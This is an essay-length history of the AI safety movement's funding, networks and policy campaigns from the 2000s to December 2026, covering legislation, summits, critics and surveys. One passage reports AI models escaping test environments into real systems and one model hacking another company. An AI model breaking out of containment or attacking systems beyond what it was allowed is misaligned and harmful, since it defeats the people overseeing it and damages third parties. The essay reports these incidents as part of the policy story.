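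Bostrom's position at Oxford also gave the argument academic standing, so journalists and officials who would never have quoted a mailing list could now quote him. In 2005 James Martin, who had grown rich writing and lecturing about computing, gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *The misfit prodigy*. The institute invited Yudkowsky to a workshop, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes (Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

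Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached many more of them. Elon Musk recommended it within weeks, and Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion. Most AI researchers took longer to persuade. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

### Puerto Rico and the AI companies

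Drexler had taken his ideas to the public first and made enemies of the chemists whose support he needed. The AI safety network risked doing the same with computer scientists, but soon after Bostrom's book appeared it began trying to win them over. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. Attendees endorsed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The wording was mild enough that thousands of people signed it. Musk gave $10 million for the research.

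*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats the meeting as a landmark. In August 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a safety research centre at Berkeley. In January 2017 a second conference, at Asilomar in California, drew up a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. The campaign now had allies inside the profession, whereas Drexler never won many.

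Some people who took the risk seriously decided to build AI themselves. Two founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, met their early backer Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they feared leaving the technology to Google. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Altman's decision to the same writings that now alarm protesters about AI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, whose stated purpose was safety.

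These companies gave the campaign well-paid research posts and, eventually, chief executives whom ministers wanted to meet. They also sped up the development that campaigners feared. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind raise money when the idea was far outside mainstream debate. His remark was partly a taunt, but the history supports it. The Manhattan Project physicists had also built what they warned about, though most began their campaign only when the bomb was nearly finished.

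### Open Philanthropy's money

From about 2015 the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It developed alongside the effective altruism movement. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, gives the sums in the table.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
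|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First group of Horizon policy fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, for research on advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for research on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

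These grants, only some of those the funder made, total about $151 million, and nearly two-thirds of that money went to CSET. The think tank's first director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. CSET says it chooses its own research and recommendations, and some of its staff focus on harms that AI already causes.

Open Philanthropy also supported student groups, which cost far less. A typical recruit might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follow the online forums, and take a job at an AI company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and a critic of the network, called this "a smart move", because people tend to keep the views they form as students. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was also a large donor, through the FTX Future Fund, until his exchange collapsed that November.

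### ChatGPT and the events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and within about two months it had roughly 100 million users. Nobody in the safety network had planned this to persuade governments, but a senator could now type a question and get a fluent answer, which did more than any thought experiment to make advanced AI seem close. Some established scientists also changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and said the progress of such systems had convinced him the danger was nearer than he had thought.

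The ideas had reached at least one government before then. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. This was one sentence in a long document, and ministers did little about the risk until 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, who had just registered a new AI company. No laboratory paused, but the letter put the subject on front pages.

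On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, released a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The charity's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The pause letter had demanded a sacrifice, but this statement committed its signatories to no policy, so competitors could sign it together. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to move the risk "further into the overton window". The charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave Vincent a more public-spirited reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that people deserved to know the stakes.

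Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini point out that he presented it as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed deeply about whether such AI was coming.

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used. They also had to share the results of their safety tests. The order also dealt with civil rights, jobs and biosecurity. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. This looseness helped the order satisfy many people, but it also makes it hard to say whose victory the order was.

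Two days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration signed there warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, challenged the emphasis on extinction, asking whether AI was not also an existential threat to a woman whose abusive partner used fake explicit photographs against her. If the order and the summit count as AI safety's first policy successes, they came 23 years after Yudkowsky started his institute.

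### The fellows in Congress

Politico's article, published a few weeks before the order, described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid their salaries through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get licences for advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

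Critics saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who had studied how new fields grow, sat on the company's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared licensing would protect the leading companies and talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, privacy and misinformation.

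Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon pursued no particular policies, did not select people for their beliefs about AI and did not direct them to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that they need not hold any particular worldview.

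The article didn't quote any of the fellows, so the other replies came from their employers. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. Congress is short of technical staff, and other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows there.

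Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not trace any clause of a bill to them, and Congress passed no licensing law. The evidence about RAND is stronger. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a licensing proposal to several people in another donor's network, said that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the proposal was unfinished. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's order. But Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House before the 2023 grants, so officials would probably have consulted them without the grants.

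### The network as an epistemic community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study who was doing AI safety work, starting with the organisations that the FTX Future Fund supported. They argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. By this they mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, whether or not they have the official recognition that Haas had in mind. The study is a qualitative analysis of four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

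Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it within days. Career advisers send newcomers to AI companies and governments. Forecasters estimate the probability of events that nobody can yet observe, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and people plan research and careers around these forecasts. Prizes attract outsiders to problems the community has chosen. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Such prizes invite disagreement, but members of the community still decide which arguments are good.

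Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the AI safety community and producing its research reinforce each other. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that the community was less interdisciplinary than people claimed. Its recruits came mainly from computing, engineering, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and read the same few books. She found most of her interviewees earnest and said they were divided over regulation.

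Other evidence partly supports her. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found no independent verification of the main claim in any of ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. But this was a pilot in which one person judged every paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Yet just over half of the researchers in the study's network had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the two fields were less separate than that figure implies.

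Researchers defend their informality by saying that AI moves quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. But the Transformer article also warns of groupthink, and it names the publication's main funder as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The eugenicists' agreement was weak evidence because so many of them relied on the same data. The 2023 signatures raise a similar problem. Hinton and Bengio had made their careers without safety grants, so their alarm is stronger evidence than the alarm of people whose salaries depended on the cause. But they too were judging machines that did not yet exist, and the arguments about those machines had been circulating for twenty years.

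### The claim of descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism. They group seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly in ethics), under the acronym TESCREAL. In a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence come from Anglo-American eugenics. They say the movement still carries the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people, and uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

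Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropian list in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

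In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people prioritize AI or worry more about something else depends on whether they expect it to threaten humanity within 30 years.

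Brennan is right that the origins of these ideas cannot settle whether the danger is real. Wiener and Hinton came to see the danger through computing, and the paperclip argument does not depend on views about heredity. The eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, whereas modern transhumanists mostly defend individual choice. Gebru and Torres nevertheless regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics.

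Their complaint about whose suffering counts does not depend on the genealogy. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025 mention race. But the method exaggerates the gap, because a language model put each paper into a single category and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination. The model would have classified most papers about racial harm as ethics rather than safety.

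### How much was deliberate

Parts of the campaign were deliberate. Open Philanthropy tried to put people who understood catastrophic risk into policy jobs, and the Center for AI Safety wrote its statement to change what politicians could discuss. The Future of Humanity Institute has observed that AI companies and government agencies now work on subjects that were once at the margins of a single philosophy department. That is true, but it does not show how much the institute contributed to the change.

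Governments would almost certainly have turned to AI in 2023 without any of these groups. The European Commission had proposed a broad AI law in April 2021, mainly to deal with uses such as facial recognition, and China issued rules for generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Sunak wanted a field in which Britain could lead after Brexit. At Camp David, Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed.

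The network's influence is easier to see in the policies governments chose. Its researchers had been developing the unusual ideas of a reporting threshold based on computing power and government institutes to test models for catastrophic risks. When officials suddenly needed advice, they had proposals ready and some already had government experience, much as Kingdon's account would predict. Government funding for safety research overtook philanthropic funding at about the same time, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, so the field no longer depended mainly on one donor.

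But nobody planned all this. The network's members founded rival companies, disagreed about licensing and lost one of their largest donors to a fraud case. Yudkowsky, who had started the first institute, did not sign the pause letter because, as he explained in *Time* in March 2023, he thought it asked for too little.

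## Setbacks and renewed alarm over AI, 2024 to 2026

Most of AI safety's successes in 2023 were executive orders, declarations and new offices, which a later government could drop without passing a law. Over the next fifteen months California's governor vetoed the network's most important bill, a new president repealed Biden's order, and the international summits shifted their focus towards investment. Interest revived suddenly in September 2026, when AI researchers warned in public that their own industry's work could kill everyone. By December many more American politicians were talking about the danger, but Congress had passed no law on it.

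### A veto in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. If a developer broke the rules and a disaster followed, the state could have sued.

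Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and Fei-Fei Li, a respected Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it would not cover a small model used in a dangerous setting.

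Haas expected experts to have most influence when they agree. On this bill, eminent computer scientists took both sides, so Newsom could reject it without appearing to reject science. He then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a report on what California should do, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York passed a similar law that December.

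### Washington and the summits change course

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress had passed nothing to replace it. In 2024 a bipartisan group under Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private, which they had objected to at the time. They run an organisation that campaigns for open policymaking, so one would expect them to favour this explanation. Congress has also failed for years to pass internet safety rules for children, even though it debated those in the open.

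The purpose of the summits changed, as well as their tone. The Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed the one at Bletchley Park, still centred on companies' safety commitments. The next, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in France. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Within months, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

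The new administration argued that the main danger was losing to China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once officials treat American leadership in AI as a national security matter, they can describe any slowdown as a strategic risk. The safety network had taught politicians that AI might soon be immensely powerful, but a politician who believes that may just as easily want to build it first as slow it down.

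The administration wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The super PACs and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's AI safety law. The Open Philanthropy grants that Politico listed in 2023 totalled about $151 million over six years, mostly for research, so Leading the Future had raised about two-thirds as much before its first campaign. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that backs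 candidates who favour regulation.

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI, called the other side a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of organisations that are funded by a few rich donors and exaggerate the danger to win regulation. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to hold back its rivals.

There was evidence for part of this, including Open Philanthropy's grants and its main donor's investment in Anthropic. Several Biden officials who had worked on AI later took jobs at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported SB 53, which would not burden start-ups because it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Other defenders pointed to the money on Sacks's side.

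Sacks was right that a small number of donors had built much of the network, but this is little evidence about whether its members were sincere and no evidence about whether they were correct. Hinton, one of the network's most valuable allies, did not depend on its money, though some of that money had gone to Bengio's safety research. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a company can sincerely want rules and also gain from them, but by 2025 the largest developers were on both sides of most bills.

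### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on the first stage of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. By his account, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

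Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

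Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee the same week. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to permanently lose control of it (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He saw a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he also published a plan to keep building (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

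Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most were Democrats, but a handful of Republicans had joined them, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session. On 15 September, the Future of Life Institute brought the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to the same stage in Washington. Both thought technology companies had too much power, but they disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether.

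The proposals then before Congress ranged from testing to prohibition.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Set federal rules for AI; the pair's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years |
| Federal evaluation programme | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the government assess and monitor AI systems |
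| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require an off switch that a person can activate |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence |
| Senate draft | A group of Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws |

The description of the Senate draft comes from Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the five had become law by early December. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, sent the House home for six weeks without acting on any of them, and Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), there was little prospect of consensus while the president opposed regulation.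 By 16 September the chance to legislate before the elections had essentially gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, and Rick Scott, a Republican senator, told reporters that Congress had not passed a budget either.

### Why it happened then

On 16 September the *Washington Post* attributed the new interest in extinction to years of advocates cultivating allies. Several events before Coxon's resignation support this account. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier. In October 2025 Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Obernolte released their draft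 in June 2026 and that a safety group complained at the time that it did too little.

Advocates had also begun trying to convince the public of the danger, a recent drive that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) described in April. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade, had decided that the field now had plenty of research and needed people to explain it, and he had appeared in a viral video with Sanders. By 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, *Axios* was covering Sanders's proposed ban.

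This groundwork explains who responded and what they proposed, but not the timing, because the same allies had been promoting the same bills for months and congressional leaders had ignored them.

Insiders' beliefs about the danger of AI were already public before September. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Musk had put it as high as 20, and Amodei had told *Axios* in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The heads of three leading companies had signed the 2023 statement. This weakens another possible explanation, that insiders were finally saying what they had long believed, although Hubinger and Marks did follow Coxon within days, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict. But millions of people heard these beliefs for the first time in September, and they heard them from Coxon, who had given up his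 shares in the company to speak.

Without private records, it is impossible to tell whether politicians had been hiding their fears. The one piece of evidence suggests the opposite, that Democrats may have found it harder that week to express doubt than fear. A senior House Democrat told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

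The behavior of AI systems had also given people more reason for concern. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the Anthropic cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, whose system had hacked another AI company. He and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The letter is direct evidence of why the two senators acted, or at least of what they thought would persuade their colleagues,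 although Congress had not panicked when the companies announced the incidents.

An earlier resignation helps to separate these causes. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left and said publicly that safety had come second to products. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, and the safety network already had donors, allies in Congress and a bill in California, but the reaction was small. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 169 million views after five days, 28 times as many as Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike. The most obvious difference in 2026 was that AI had become far more capable and had visibly escaped its makers' control. Capability and incidents therefore probably did the most to make people receptive, while Coxon determined which week the reaction came and advocates supplied the bills and a public platform.

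The comparison is rough because Coxon's warning was blunter than Leike's and advocates had been working for two years longer. Americans had also grown angrier with AI companies over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. That anger had nothing to do with extinction, but it made many people ready to believe the worst of the companies.

### From the midterms to December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Few of them owed their seats to AI safety, because AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But the new majority planned bills to require independent tests of advanced models, clarify when companies are liable for harm, and protect households from the cost of powering data centres (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion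 in value in the days after the vote. Investors feared that Congress would slow AI down, and also doubted that the industry's enormous spending would pay off.

AI safety then became an issue in a Democratic leadership contest. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate majority. He named "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" as the party's three priorities (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted a plan for regulation on the first day and a select committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, the process of AI improving itself that Yudkowsky had written about in 2000.

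Van Hollen answered four days later with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that Van Hollen cited recent cyberattacks rather than extinction. Schumer had named the energy costs of data centres as one of his priorities. Both men were asking colleagues for votes, so their plans are better evidence of what Democratic senators wanted to hear than of what either candidate believed.

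Passing a law will be much harder. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought legislation was more likely than people expected because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

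Meanwhile, the safety campaign had turned against Anthropic, one of its own companies. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The charity's one-sentence statement in 2023 had been mild enough for Amodei to sign, but now the charity accused his company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. According to The Next Web and the charity, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some who want AI to develop faster.

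On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for six months and no laboratory had agreed, so a delay of any length was new. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

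### What experts and the public believe

The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. That estimate should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, but both groups numbered in the hundreds or more, so the gap suggests that many researchers did not have a settled estimate. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who were worried about AI may have been more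 likely to take part.

For a 2025 paper, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to examine why they disagree. They fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument behind the paperclip example.

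The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, in which case explaining the ideas could change minds. But the lack of concern could equally have come first, since people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The 78 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe can agree that researchers should be concerned. The sample was small, and both surveys came before the events of 2026.

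Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years was therefore higher than the typical researcher's estimate in 2023 and covered a much shorter period. Many researchers, however, had given similar or higher figures for the long run. *Axios* explains that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that nobody would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing.

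Polls of the American public by Reuters/Ipsos, YouGov, the Pew Research Center and Gallup give very different impressions depending on the question.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61 per cent yes, 22 per cent no |
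| Gallup, April to May 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80 per cent yes |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Same as in 2023 | 43 per cent very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew, June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50 per cent more concerned, 10 per cent more excited |

The questions are shortened here. Fear of extinction hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. General concern, as measured by Pew, rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed level. So the public became uneasy roughly three years before Congress did. This fits Overton's view that politicians follow public opinion, though his theory does not explain the delay.

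By the autumn of 2026 people seem to have cared more about AI. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking its risks seriously enough. Hickok and Rotenberg report that in the November exit poll more than half of voters called AI and data centres "a crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But because that question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction.

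### Promotion and distraction

Many critics think the alarm helps the companies that build AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that *Axios* put at up to $2 trillion, and a product sounds more powerful if people think it might end the world. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest a different financial motive: Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that a slowdown might suit them. They also say the government could use existing laws against the companies without a panic. On the right, The Daily Wire complained that reporters had not mentioned that Coxon worked at Anthropic for only four months.

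Researchers are unlikely to have invented the fear of extinction to raise a share price. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he gave up his equity to make it. A head of alignment science who wanted to attract investors would also have little reason to say that the company had no plan for controlling its future product. The argument is older than the companies, since Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003. The charity that has done most to publicise the risk of extinction spent November attacking Anthropic.

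Companies can profit from a fear even when their staff sincerely hold it. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky's warnings had helped DeepMind raise money, and Amodei agreed with most of Coxon's criticism and kept building AI. Trump, who also thinks the fear is false, expects it to hurt the companies. He wrote that the regulation industry leaders were asking for would bankrupt them.

Others object that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Participants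 who read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which most people ranked above catastrophe.

A headline experiment cannot show how politicians respond, since they lack the time to address everything that worries them. In 2026, though, concern about extinction did not push ordinary harms off the agenda in Congress. Johnson planned to put only one AI measure to the House in September, a narrow bill on data centres, and in November Democrats listed electricity costs alongside safety tests.

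Lennard's objection has more force against the bargains lawmakers make. The Senate draft would have given the federal government power to block dangerous models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, which deal with matters such as discrimination and children's use of chatbots. If Congress passes a law on those terms, people AI is harming now could lose protection in exchange for rules about a future disaster.

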